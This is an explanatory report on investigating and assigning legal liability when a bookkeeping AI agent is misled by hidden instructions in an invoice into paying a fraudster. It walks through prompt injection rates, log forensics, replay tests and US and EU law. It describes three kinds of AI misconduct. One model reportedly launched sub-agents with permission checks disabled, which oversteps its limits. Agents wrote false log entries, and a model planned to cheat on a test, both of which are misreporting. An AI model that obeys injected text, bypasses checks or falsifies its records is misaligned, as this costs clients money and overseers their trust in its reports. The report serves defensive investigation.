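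A bookkeeping firm can't estimate its own risk directly from these figures, because much of the protection comes from safeguards around the model that the firm may not have. The 31% in the title of VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* is for Opus 4.8. Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own software, had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but a system with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass all 129 about 7% of the time. VentureBeat also found that companies tested such different things that their results were hard to compare. Of the system documents it examined in 2026, Anthropic's had injection results for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI's for one and Google's for none.

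PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding weaknesses, but its tasks resemble bookkeeping more than a short test does.

A benchmark also measures how often an attack works, which is different from how often an order is bad. If one invoice in 500 contained such an attack and 2% of the attacks worked, one order in 25,000 would come from a misled agent, far below the one in a thousand assumed earlier. But fraudsters who use the same commercial agent can practise on their own copy, so a test that stops after 15 attempts may understate what a patient fraudster could do.

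### Which copy, and which sub-agent

A signature can identify a piece of software or one running instance of it. Flanagan reports that a joint session at the latest meeting of the IETF, the main internet standards body, discussed how loosely people had treated this distinction in an existing sign-in standard. A key shared by every copy of a product identifies only the product, which is enough to recall a faulty version. The bookkeeping firm's agent has its own key, so its signature identifies one instance.

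Even identifying the instance may be too broad for an investigator, because one instance can work on hundreds of tasks in a month. Hood adds separate identifiers for the session and the task. With these, the investigator could go straight to the run in which the agent read the doctored invoice, assuming the log of that run was intact.

Many agents also create sub-agents to do part of a job. Agent-0417 might use one sub-agent to read invoices and another to pay them. A good design gives each sub-agent its own key and a delegation record signed by agent-0417. The bank then follows the records from the paying sub-agent back to the client, and an order must be within the limit at every step. If the client allows $50,000, the firm allows agent-0417 $20,000, and agent-0417 tries to give its sub-agent $60,000, the sub-agent can spend at most $20,000.

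This helps to contain a sub-agent but can also make the cause harder to see. The fraudster may mislead the sub-agent that reads the invoice, which then passes the false account number to the paying sub-agent. The paying sub-agent never sees the invoice and signs an ordinary order. The bank can trace the signatures to the paying sub-agent and then to the firm, but it receives nothing signed by the sub-agent that was misled. Hood's format allows a record to refer to earlier actions by other agents, but the draft does not specify how different platforms would reconcile such records.

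Limits on sub-agents also need outside enforcement. Anthropic found cases of Mythos 5.1 launching sub-agents with permission checks disabled, apparently to finish the user's task. These and other workarounds made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A sub-agent launched this way might exceed a limit set in the firm's own software, but not one that the bank checks.

### The confused deputy

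Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where Tymshare stored its billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

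Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which it was using. The customer chose the file, and the company's permission let the compiler destroy it, though nobody had impersonated the compiler or broken its code. In the bookkeeping case, the fraudster chooses the account and the client's delegation record lets the agent pay it. Neither program can just refuse such input, since customers are supposed to name an output file and suppliers are supposed to give their bank details. The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler because text in an invoice can also change what the agent tries to do, whereas the compiler took only a file name from the customer.

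Hardy considers several fixes. Blocking the name of the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would stop some legitimate uses. Tymshare tried letting the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers a capability, a token that identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the customer's own output file. The customer would have no capability for the billing file, so could not direct the compiler to it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) argues that AI agents need the same solution.

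### Authority for a single payment

For a payment, the equivalent of a capability is an authorisation for one transaction, such as $6,200 to the paper supplier's known account for a particular invoice, valid until Friday. The client would give the agent this authorisation instead of the power to pay anyone up to $50,000. An agent misled by a doctored invoice could still try to pay the fraudster, but the bank would refuse because the agent would have no authorisation for that account.

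This is a good reply to the likelihood-ratio argument, because whether the bank accepts an order now depends on where the money is going. Suppose the rule blocks 90% of misled orders and holds up 5% of honest ones. An accepted order then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and odds of 1 to 999 that the order was misled become roughly 1 to 9,500. The rule also works against the thief with the copied key, as long as the client signs authorisations with a key the thief doesn't have.

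How much fraud this blocks depends on where the account number in the authorisation comes from. If the client takes it from records of earlier payments, the $48,000 order fails. If the agent copies it from the invoice and the client signs without checking another source, the authorisation names the fraudster's account and every check passes. A fraudster therefore has good reason to pose as a new supplier, which has no payment history, or as an existing supplier that has changed banks.

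Some payments by a misled agent would also go to approved accounts. Hidden instructions might get the agent to pay a real supplier twice, or to pay an inflated bill from a supplier involved in the fraud. An authorisation tied to one invoice and one amount should stop the double payment, but it won't stop the inflated one if the client has approved that amount.

The other difficulty is that a firm paying 400 invoices a month gains little from an agent if someone has to approve each one. If only 20 involve new or changed accounts, a person could check those and let the agent pay the rest under standing authorisations for known accounts, though this would give less protection against inflated bills. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports that several identity organisations, including the FIDO Alliance, are building layers for verifiable trust and human approval. Approval helps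 only if the person looks at something the fraudster didn't write. A clerk who compares the $48,000 order with the doctored invoice will find matching account numbers. The clerk needs to phone the supplier on a number the firm already had, not the one on the invoice.

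## Reconstructing why the agent acted

Every check on the $48,000 order passed, so an investigator who wants to know why agent-0417 paid the fraudster has to look beyond the order. A sensible sequence is to save the records that will disappear soonest, collect what the agent read and what it had permission to do, put everything on one timeline, and then test the remaining explanations. This work has no settled standard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) offers a procedure but calls it a first scaffold, and nobody has yet evaluated it on a large set of real investigations.

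### Saving the records before they disappear

In ordinary computer forensics, investigators collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems and list nine layers of evidence, starting with the quickest to vanish:

1. the memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite;
2. the context window, meaning the full text the model received, including the firm's instructions and the invoice;
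3. messages to and from tools while they are in transit;
4. the working memory of the machine that runs the agent program;
5. logs of requests to the model and its responses;
6. collections of documents that the agent searches;
7. saved records of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory;
8. the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training;
9. the training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

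By the time the client complains, the first four layers are gone unless someone was already recording them. The last two still exist, but the firm can't access them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence that best explains an incident is therefore often the hardest to get for whoever was affected first. This is a serious problem if someone has poisoned a model's training data. It is less serious for a doctored invoice, because the text the model received is much more useful than the weights, and the firm can keep a copy of it.

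The firm's most important deadline is probably set by the vendor's deletion schedule. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that it had agreed with some customers to store nothing. The client may first hear of the fraud when the real supplier asks why nobody has paid, which could easily be more than 30 days later. The firm should therefore ask the vendor to preserve the records as soon as anyone suspects a problem. It should also stop the agent so that its memory and supplier list don't keep changing, then copy both.

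Besides the agent's inputs, actions and reasoning, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have each tool's version and state, and any errors. In the bookkeeping case, the investigator needs the original invoice file, since a printout would not show the hidden text. The investigator also needs the text that the agent's PDF reader extracted, because the model may have received only that, along with the results of any supplier lookup, the delegation record in force that day, and the model's settings. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw agent, found that an agent's configuration, accumulated knowledge, communication channels and actions leave different traces and need different kinds of analysis.

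It can be hard to establish which model version an agent was using, because a vendor may update or retire a model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want vendors to provide "model version attestation", a timestamped and checkable link between an agent's behaviour and the model, settings and documents behind it. In their hypothetical example, a financial advisory firm's agent steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The vendor can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence, and the firm can reconstruct part of the path with medium confidence. The regulator reaches a conclusion with low confidence, because it sees only the outputs and the vendor has already updated the model.

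If agent-0417 splits the work between sub-agents, the investigator also needs a record of what passed between them. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, says these handoffs typically go unlogged. She proposes that regulators require a record of each one, including which developer built the agent.

### Putting the records on one timeline

The records come from computers whose clocks disagree. Suppose the agent's log shows the invoice text being sent to the model at 10:01:10 and the payment order going out at 10:02:00, but the model vendor's log shows the invoice text arriving at 10:04:12. Without correcting for the clock difference, the logs would suggest that the agent paid about two minutes before the model read the invoice, and therefore that the invoice did not prompt the payment.

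The investigator can correct this with an event that both systems recorded. The agent's request to the model appears in both logs about three minutes apart, so the agent's clock is about three minutes slow. With that correction, the order left at about 10:05:02, after the model had read the invoice. If the bank's records show the order arriving at 10:05:03, the correction is probably right. A single matching event would not reveal that the clock was drifting or that someone had reset it, so the investigator should compare several.

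METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much harder it is to reconstruct why agents acted when many are involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion using about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. The timestamps in its charts are reconstructed and may be slightly off, and its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Reconstructing a single payment would be far easier, because a person could read every record of it in an afternoon.

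### What a tamper-evident log can establish

Much of the timeline comes from the firm's own log, and the firm has a motive to edit it. A hash-chained log makes editing detectable by linking each entry's fingerprint, or hash, to the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, has a typical construction:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,i\,\|\,e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the entry before it, and the double bar joins the pieces end to end. $H$ is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an entry alters its hash and every later hash in the log.

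If the firm edits only entry 412 of 1,000, anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. But the firm runs the software, so it could also recompute the 589 hashes from that entry to the end, leaving no break. It could also delete the last few entries undetected, since no later entry would fail to match.

The remedy is anchoring, which means regularly giving the latest hash to somebody outside the firm. If the firm later rewrites the entries covered by that hash, the new hash will not match the one the outsider holds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes several anchors, including timestamping services, public append-only logs and blockchains. It adds that if the operator controls the append-only log, everyone else still has to trust the operator. The firm can also rewrite entries undetected until the next anchor, so if it anchors every hour on the hour, it has until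 11:00 to change the record of an event at 10:05.

In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can also erase the contents of old entries for privacy but keep their hashes, so the chain still passes its check. This makes it harder to find causes, because nobody can recover an invoice from its hash. If the client or the email provider still has the file, though, the investigator can hash that copy and confirm that it is the one the agent opened.

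Even a perfectly anchored log can be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design of this type, lists completeness as a non-goal because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce these omissions by moving the recording out of the agent's reach. Separate recorders would number every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and delegation. If somebody later removed tool call 57, the jump from 56 to 58 would reveal the removal. An action that went through none of these five points would not be numbered, so the log would not show that it was missing.

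The best check for omissions in an agent's log is a record that somebody else keeps. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) uses the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, but Zhao tests the claim against two other records, the approvals on an authorisation server and the deliveries at the mail gateway. One delivered email has a confirmation in the agent's own chat interface but no approval on the server, which contradicts the firm's claim if the server's record is complete. For the bookkeeping firm, the bank statement can be used in the same way as the gateway's record. Every payment should appear in both the statement and the agent's log.

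False entries are harder to catch than missing ones because the software hashes true and false entries the same way. If the log contains "supplier confirmed new account by phone" and nobody made a call, the chain will protect the false statement from later changes. METR found false entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts it examined after the Hugging Face incident. An investigator should therefore check any entry the case depends on against an outside record, such as the phone company's.

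### Ruling out causes with the records

Each explanation for the lost $48,000 should leave a different pattern across the firm's, the vendor's and the bank's records.

| Explanation | What the investigator should find |
|---|---|
| Hidden text misled the agent | The text in the model's input shortly before it chose to pay |
| The agent erred by itself | A mix-up of two payees, with nothing hostile in the input |
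| A thief used a copied key | An order at the bank with no matching run in the agent's or vendor's logs |
| Someone altered the supplier list | A change to the account number in the list before the payment |
| The firm was dishonest | Staff instructions to pay the account, or an invoice that came from inside the firm |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun insist that investigators keep open the possibility that there was no attack and a properly working model produced the harmful result. Otherwise, an investigator who expects an attacker may treat any odd-looking document as evidence of one.

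*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an elimination of this kind. A research agent had written a report with false information about a share price. The model might have made it up, a web page might have misled the agent, or someone might have poisoned the firm's document collection. The agent's log was detailed enough to rule out the first two. But it didn't show which part of the program had let the bad document in, and after using the log to narrow the search, the analyst still had 1,518 possible places in the code to check. Cai and colleagues built a tool that groups these places by the kind of source they read from. An analyst using the tool found the right entry point in all eight attacks on five applications. They designed it for programs with a fixed sequence of steps, so it may not work as well for the bookkeeping agent, whose model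 chooses its own next step.

More than one explanation can also be right at once. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Here the agent's software passed hidden text straight to the model (system), a fraudster sent a doctored invoice (contextual), and the model treated a supplier's document as a source of instructions (cognitive). They give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract private data. From public information, they could not determine whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those two failures might need different repairs, and investigators could tell which had occurred only from the detailed logs.

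### Running the payment again

Finding the hidden text in the model's input doesn't establish that it made the difference, because the agent might have paid the altered account anyway. To find out, the investigator can restore the agent to its state just before it opened the invoice, then run it repeatedly with and without the hidden text. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should have evidence from this kind of test. Someone who only reads the finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it.

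The replays need a stand-in for the bank, or the firm will pay the fraudster again. They also need a working copy of the supplier list as it was that day. Recorded tool results are not enough, because an agent replayed without the hidden text may look up things it didn't look up in the original run.

Suppose the investigator runs the agent 40 times with each version of the invoice (the figures are invented). With the invoice as received, the agent pays the fraudster in 34 runs. With the hidden text removed but the altered bank details left in, it pays the fraudster in 1 run. In the other 39, it detects that the account doesn't match the supplier list and asks a person.

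The client wants to know whether the real payment would have gone through without the text. Let $a$ be the share of runs that would pay either way, $b$ the share that would pay only with the text, and $c$ the share that would pay only without it. Nobody can observe the same run both ways, but the two sets of runs give estimates of two sums:

$$a+b=\frac{34}{40}=0.85 \qquad a+c=\frac{1}{40}=0.025$$

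Among runs that pay on the real invoice, the share that needed the hidden text is $b/(a+b)$. If the text never prevents a payment that would otherwise happen, then $c=0$ and $a=0.025$, so

$$\frac{b}{a+b}=1-\frac{a}{a+b}=1-\frac{0.025}{0.85}\approx 0.97$$

This is the estimated 97% chance that the text was necessary. Assuming $c=0$ is cautious, because a value above zero would make $a$ smaller and the result higher.

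The 97% is imprecise because it comes from a small number of runs. The 95% intervals (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples) are about 71% to 93% for the rate with the text and 0.4% to 13% for the rate without it. Using the low end of the first and the high end of the second gives 1 − 0.129/0.709, or about 82%. Ten times as many runs with the same rates would raise that figure to about 94%. Model calls are cheap compared with $48,000, so there is little reason to stop at 40.

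The estimate depends on several other assumptions:

- The agent really made the payment. If a thief with a copied key had sent the order, the replays would come out exactly the same, because they measure what the agent tends to do with this invoice. The investigator has to match the order to a run in the logs first.
- The restored agent behaves like the original. It needs the same model version, settings, memory, tools and permissions, and it should have no more reason to think it is in a test.
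- The edit removed only the hidden text. Deleting it might also have changed how the PDF reader extracted the rest of the page. Pakhomov and Nijkamp include length-matched placebo text among their types of test, and here the investigator could put harmless hidden text of the same length in the same place.
- The runs are independent, so a stored response from one doesn't feed into the next.

The second assumption is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent environment at 24 points and continued from each saved copy with a fixed list of actions and no AI model. The copies' hashes matched the originals, but the continued runs diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five copies restored from the same point always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not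 have revealed the problem. The saved copies lacked the position in the random-number sequence that determined when tools failed. Once the researchers restored that too, every run matched. The divergences never changed the final score, and nobody has measured whether such differences would alter a real model's behaviour.

An exact match is often impossible with a vendor's model. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models can give different answers to identical input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The investigator therefore has to compare rates across many runs. Replaying the unaltered invoice also helps check the reconstruction. If only 2 of 40 replays had paid the fraudster, that would have meant either that the real payment was a fluke or that the restored agent lacked something the original had.

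Replay can also locate the step where the agent decided to act. In Shah's invented example, a support agent reads a customer's message containing a hidden order to issue a refund, looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, and then does so. The agent had already decided by the time it issued the refund, so that last step is the wrong one to blame. Shah's method reruns the agent from each step onward and picks the last step where a rerun still clearly changes the outcome. The method found the right step in a small simulation where Shah knew the answer in advance, but Shah did not test its accuracy on real incidents.

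Removing one thing at a time can mislead when two causes would each have been enough. If the fraudster had put the same instructions in the invoice and in the covering email, deleting either one would change very little. Groups of agents raise the same difficulty, and Sardianos and colleagues worry that someone could exploit it deliberately by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents. They propose comparing the effect of removing all the agents with the effects of removing each one alone:

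$$\rho=\frac{v(\text{all})-\sum_a v(a)}{v(\text{all})}$$

Here $v$ is how far the probability of harm falls after the removal. If three paying sub-agents cover for one another, removing any one might lower the probability of the bad payment by 0.02, while removing all three lowers it by 0.90. Then $\rho$ is (0.90 − 0.06)/0.90, or about 0.93. A value near 1 means the group as a whole produced the harm, although no single member was decisive.

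Even if the hidden text was very likely necessary, other causes could have been necessary too. If the delegation record had set the limit at $40,000, the bank would have refused the order in all 40 runs. The replay also can't identify who wrote the hidden text. If a dishonest firm had planted the invoice in its own inbox, the replay would produce the same 34 and 1, so the investigator would need the email provider's records to find out where the invoice came from.

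### Finding the faulty step automatically

Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried asking a model to read the log and name the step that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, built from 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The correct answer for each run is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

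Accuracy has improved a lot since then. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models for the answer. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built EMFA, a method that uses the older GPT-4o to trace how an error spreads from step to step.

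| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (Liao and colleagues) | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

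The results from Zheng and colleagues for long logs seem to come from only 28 runs, since every percentage they give is a multiple of 1/28. The difference between 36% and 39% is therefore a single run. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so current figures may well be higher.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) used a small open-weight model, and many of the model's answers for long logs missed the correct step by more than 30 steps. At these accuracies, a model is useful for choosing which steps to replay first, but blaming a company's agent on the model's answer alone would be reckless.

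The answer key came from three experts, who spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They did not rerun the agents with the mistake corrected, so the scores measure agreement with expert opinion. The failures were ordinary mistakes on research tasks. A hidden instruction in an invoice might be easier to spot than a subtle reasoning error, or harder if the attacker had disguised it well.

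Counting labels over many incidents can also produce false patterns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks in a test collection had arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the labelled test cases used that route, so the high share alone doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment, the data were consistent with service responses being either more or less dangerous than local files.

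### What the agent wrote about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can be very informative. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that wrote out a plan to cheat on a test by skipping part of it. An investigator will therefore want to read what agent-0417 wrote before it paid. If it wrote "the invoice tells me to skip the account check", the investigator would know that the hidden text had reached the model and could test a specific explanation by replay.

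However, Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its actions, and that training which penalises models for reasoning about cheating can teach them to hide it. Zheng and colleagues asked small open-weight models to find the faulty step in logs of other agents' work, then compared their answers with what a simple classifier could read from the models' internal activity. On short logs, Qwen 7B named the faulty step at most 14% of the time, while the classifier found it 48% of the time. This doesn't directly measure how honestly an agent explains its own mistakes, but it shows that a model's answer can leave out information the model has.

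Sardianos and colleagues treat an agent's account of itself as something to be explained, and their system never accepts it as evidence of a cause. That rule seems right for a final finding but too strict for deciding what to investigate. The reasoning also has to come from the original run. If someone asks agent-0417 a week later why it paid, the model will read whatever remains of the log and write a plausible explanation, much as an outsider would. If the log still includes the invoice, its hidden instructions may influence that explanation too.

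The investigator can use the replays to measure how informative the written reasoning is. Suppose the reasoning mentions the hidden instruction in 25 of the 34 runs that paid the fraudster, and gives an ordinary reason in the other nine, such as the invoice being due. Anyone who read only the reasoning would then miss the hidden instruction's influence in about a quarter of the misled runs. If the reasoning in the original run also gave an ordinary reason, that would be weak evidence that the invoice had not misled the agent.

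## Deciding who is legally responsible when the agent was misled or compromised

Suppose the replays have convinced everyone that hidden text in the invoice misled agent-0417. The client has lost $48,000 and still owes the real supplier. It could sue the bookkeeping firm, the model vendor or the fraudster, but not the agent, which cannot pay damages or appear in court. In a June 2026 overview, the law firm FKKS says US law has not settled who is legally responsible for an AI agent's actions, and it expects courts to apply existing doctrines. The main ones are agency law, negligence and product liability.

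### Whose act the payment was

In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. The bookkeeping firm is therefore the client's legal agent, but Agent-0417 probably isn't anyone's legal agent, because a program can't agree to anything. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody expected. FKKS nevertheless expects courts to use the familiar categories of authority to decide when an AI agent's act binds someone.

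Actual authority comes from what the principal has communicated to the agent. For an AI agent, the evidence could be a command, a permission setting or a history of letting it do the same kind of task. Here it is the delegation record, which allows payments of the client's invoices up to $50,000. The record shows whether the amount and date were within the agent's authority, but not whether sending money to a fraudster counts as paying an invoice. With a human clerk, a court would look at what the clerk reasonably understood the client to want, so a clerk fooled by a convincing forgery might well have had authority. Because a program has no understanding to examine, the court would probably have to consider how a competent clerk would have understood the same documents.

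Someone has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that they have authority. The bank saw a valid delegation record from the client, so the misled agent's order probably had apparent authority even if it lacked actual authority. If a thief sent the order with a copied key, the bank's position is weaker, because the client vouched only for agent-0417. The bank would need another argument, such as that the client or the firm carelessly led it to believe the order was authorized, or knew about the theft and warned nobody.

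A delegation record also can't give permission on behalf of a third party. In March 2026, a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet, an agent made by Perplexity that logged into users' Amazon accounts and shopped for them. According to FKKS, the court found that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's, and that Amazon would probably win its claims under hacking law. By June, the case had reached the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

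The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, governs many of the messages around a payment but leaves bank transfers like this one to payment law. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and anyone may prove this in any manner, including by showing how effective the security procedure was. Suppose agent-0417 had also signed a reply confirming the new bank details. The reply would be the firm's act even if hidden text had misled the agent, because the agent is the firm's tool. If a thief had signed the reply with a copied key, it wouldn't be the firm's act, and the firm could use its own and the vendor's logs as evidence of that. Attribution alone doesn't make a message binding, because section 9 leaves the message's effect to the context, the parties' agreement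 and other law.

Section 10 deals with changes and errors in transmission. Suppose the client and the supplier had agreed that the supplier would sign its invoices, and the firm's agent didn't check the signature on this one. If a check would have revealed the altered account number, the supplier could disregard the altered version and still demand payment. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies. The section also protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 chairs instead of 10, and gets no chance to correct it. It gives no similar protection to a business whose own agent errs.

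Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A misled agent that orders 500 printers from an honest seller's agent may therefore have bound its operator. If the seller had planted the hidden text, the operator could use ordinary fraud law to cancel the contract, but would have to show where the text came from.

### What a careful firm would have done

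To win a negligence claim, the client must show that the firm owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the loss. The client can use the registry to identify which firm to sue. There is little doubt that the firm owed a duty, because it agreed to handle the client's payments. But proving carelessness and causation requires facts that no identity system records.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, say an operator can be negligent by choosing an agent without reasonable checks or by failing to supervise it afterwards. They think a claim for poor supervision fits better when the agent itself picks other agents for parts of the job. FKKS expects the standard to change quickly. A firm that lets its agent work with little oversight may look reasonable today but negligent in a few years, once the industry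 has settled on good practice.

US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. (If the precaution only works some of the time, the right-hand side should count only the loss it prevents.)

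Take a firm that pays 400 invoices a month, 20 of them to new or changed accounts. Phoning those 20 suppliers, at ten minutes a call and $30 an hour, would cost $1,200 a year. Suppose, as before, that one payment in 25,000 goes to a fraudster. Nearly all of these would go to new or changed accounts, which receive only one payment in 20, so the rate for those accounts is about one in 1,250. If the average loss is $48,000 and a phone call catches nine frauds in ten, the calls would prevent

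$$240\times\frac{1}{1{,}250}\times 0.9\times \$48{,}000\approx \$8{,}300$$

a year, about seven times what they cost. These figures are invented, and few courts would calculate so finely. But a firm that never phoned anyone about a changed account would have a hard time defending itself.

The firm could reply that the fraudster caused the loss. A third party's crime can break the link between carelessness and harm, but generally not when the conduct was careless because it risked that crime. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't escape liability for a theft by blaming the thief. Fraudsters were altering bank details on invoices long before AI agents existed, and by late 2026 they were also adding hidden instructions to invoices. A finance business would therefore struggle to argue that this kind of crime was unforeseeable.

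Each failing matters only if it let this particular fraud through, though, and that depends on how the payment happened.

| What the firm failed to do | The invoice misled the agent | A thief used a copied key |
|---|---|---|
| Phone the supplier about the new account | Probably caused the loss | Made no difference |
| Remove hidden text from invoices | Probably caused the loss | Made no difference |
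| Keep the key in a chip that never releases it | Made no difference | Probably caused the loss |
| Have the bank accept only approved accounts | Probably caused the loss | Probably caused the loss |

Proving that the firm kept its key in an ordinary file does not help a client if an invoice misled the agent.

The vendor is harder to sue in negligence. US courts generally don't impose a duty to protect strangers from pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from injury to a person or damage to property. The client has no contract with the vendor, and misdirected money is almost certainly a loss of this kind. Exceptions vary by state, and the client would need to fit one of them.

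### When the software counts as defective

Product liability allows a claim against the maker of a defective product, in principle without proof that the maker was careless. US law recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. Gabison and Xian note that courts may judge a design by comparing it with the available alternatives, which makes the maker's care relevant again. They add that software resembles both a product and a service, and that harm from a service usually leads to a negligence claim instead. Here the client might argue that the agent should have required human approval for large payments, which is one of the design-defect theories FKKS describes. But US product liability largely excludes pure economic loss.

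The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers (European Parliament and Council, *liability for defective products*, 2024). It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the official summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so as of early December no court has applied it to an AI agent. An agent already on sale stays under the old rules, though a later upgrade that substantially modified it might count as a new product.

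Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, for instance if the product fails to meet safety-relevant security requirements. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Warnings alone don't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor couldn't protect itself just by publishing its agent's failure rate. A product doesn't become defective just because a better one is released. Courts have yet to decide whether an agent that obeys 2% of hidden instructions is defective, or what rate would be low enough.

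A manufacturer can also be liable for not supplying a security update, unless supplying or installing it was beyond the manufacturer's control, for example because the owner never installed it. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for prompt injection, which researchers have discussed publicly since 2022.

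The directive is unusually helpful to victims of an attack. Under Article 13, a manufacturer can't pay less on the grounds that a third party's act contributed to the damage. Recital 55, part of the explanatory text, gives the example of somebody exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. If an agent's weakness to hidden text is a defect, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the person who wrote the text. The manufacturer may pay less if the victim was also negligent.

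However, the directive would not help the client recover its $48,000. Article 5 gives a right to compensation only to natural persons, so a client that is a company has no claim. Article 6 limits the damage covered to death and personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Money sent to the wrong account is none of these, and recital 24 explicitly excludes pure economic loss, though it leaves open claims under other national laws.

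A homeowner could have a much better claim. Suppose a household agent reads an email with hidden instructions and turns off the heating in January, and the pipes burst. The homeowner could claim for the property damage from the agent's manufacturer. The model vendor might be liable too, because the directive treats a digital service as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. In that case, the homeowner could seek the full amount from either company. But the reason the heating went off would still matter, even though the directive eases the burden of proof in complex cases. If a burglar had turned it off using a stolen password, any defect would be in the login system, not the model.

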